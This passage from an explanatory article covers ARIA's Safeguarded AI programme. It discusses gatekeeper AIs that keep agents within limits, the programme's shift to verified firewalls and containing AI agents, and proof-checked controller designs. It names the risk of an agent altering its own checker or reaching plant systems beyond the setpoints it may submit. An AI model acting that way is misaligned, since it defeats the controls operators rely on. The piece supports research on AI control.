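Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funding body, has a £59 million programme that aims to provide stronger guarantees. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a "gatekeeper" AI that would assess the risks of other agents and keep them within agreed limits for one application, such as balancing an electricity grid. Nine research teams joined the programme to develop quantitative safety guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

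ARIA wrote that the programme's success would depend on showing that the gatekeeper works in a safety-critical domain. It has since moved away from testing this in physical systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, so he saw much less value in funding a team to develop specialised ones. The £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

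ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though the existing projects will run to their scheduled end. ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight new cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million, including work on containing AI agents. In the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Neither source reports a measured result from a gatekeeper running a physical plant.

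ARIA changed course before the main demonstration, so this does not show that gatekeepers fail. The new work may also help meet one of the conditions above, that the agent can't change its checker. Dalrymple's leading idea was a firewall with a mathematical proof that it works correctly, to protect internet connections to systems such as power grids and waterworks. A firewall can't check whether 52 °F water will keep a server hall cool, but it could make it much harder for an agent that should only submit setpoints to reach anything else.

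Formally verified software has been tested on real machines. Ammann cites HACMS, an American defence research programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. She acknowledges that the work needed for such proofs has scaled poorly with the size of the system, and hopes that AI will change this.

For physical systems, Ammann describes a design much like Simplex, with one certificate that covers the controller, monitor and backup together. AI agents would search for the proof, and a small trusted program would check it. Engineers would need to trust the model of the plant and the written definition of safe behaviour, but not the agent that found the proof.

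Those are the parts a sceptic has most reason to doubt. BCOOLER's facility managers could not list all the limits of plants they already ran. CISA notes that rare safety-related cases are difficult to capture in industrial data. One team in ARIA's programme interviewed more than 80 people to model supply chains in a single industry, pharmaceuticals, and find uses for safeguarded AI in them. Engineers can't write the model in advance for an agent whose next task is unknown.

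The definition of safety can also go wrong in its wording. As one example, Ammann suggests an upper limit on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. With $\delta$ as the extra risk that people will accept, one way to write this is

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{controller}) \le P(\text{harm} \mid \text{no action}) + \delta.$$

If a disruption counts as harm, nearly any controller for an elongated plasma would pass the test. Without control the plasma is lost almost at once, so the probability of harm on the right-hand side is close to 1. A comparison with the conventional controller would be much stricter.

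Ammann leaves open how quickly verification can spread from cybersecurity to other kinds of engineering. An operator can let a general agent choose chiller setpoints before that is settled, provided the agent has no other access to the plant. The agent then only proposes setpoints, while separate software and the people who maintain it decide which ones are safe. This is consistent with CISA's view that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.
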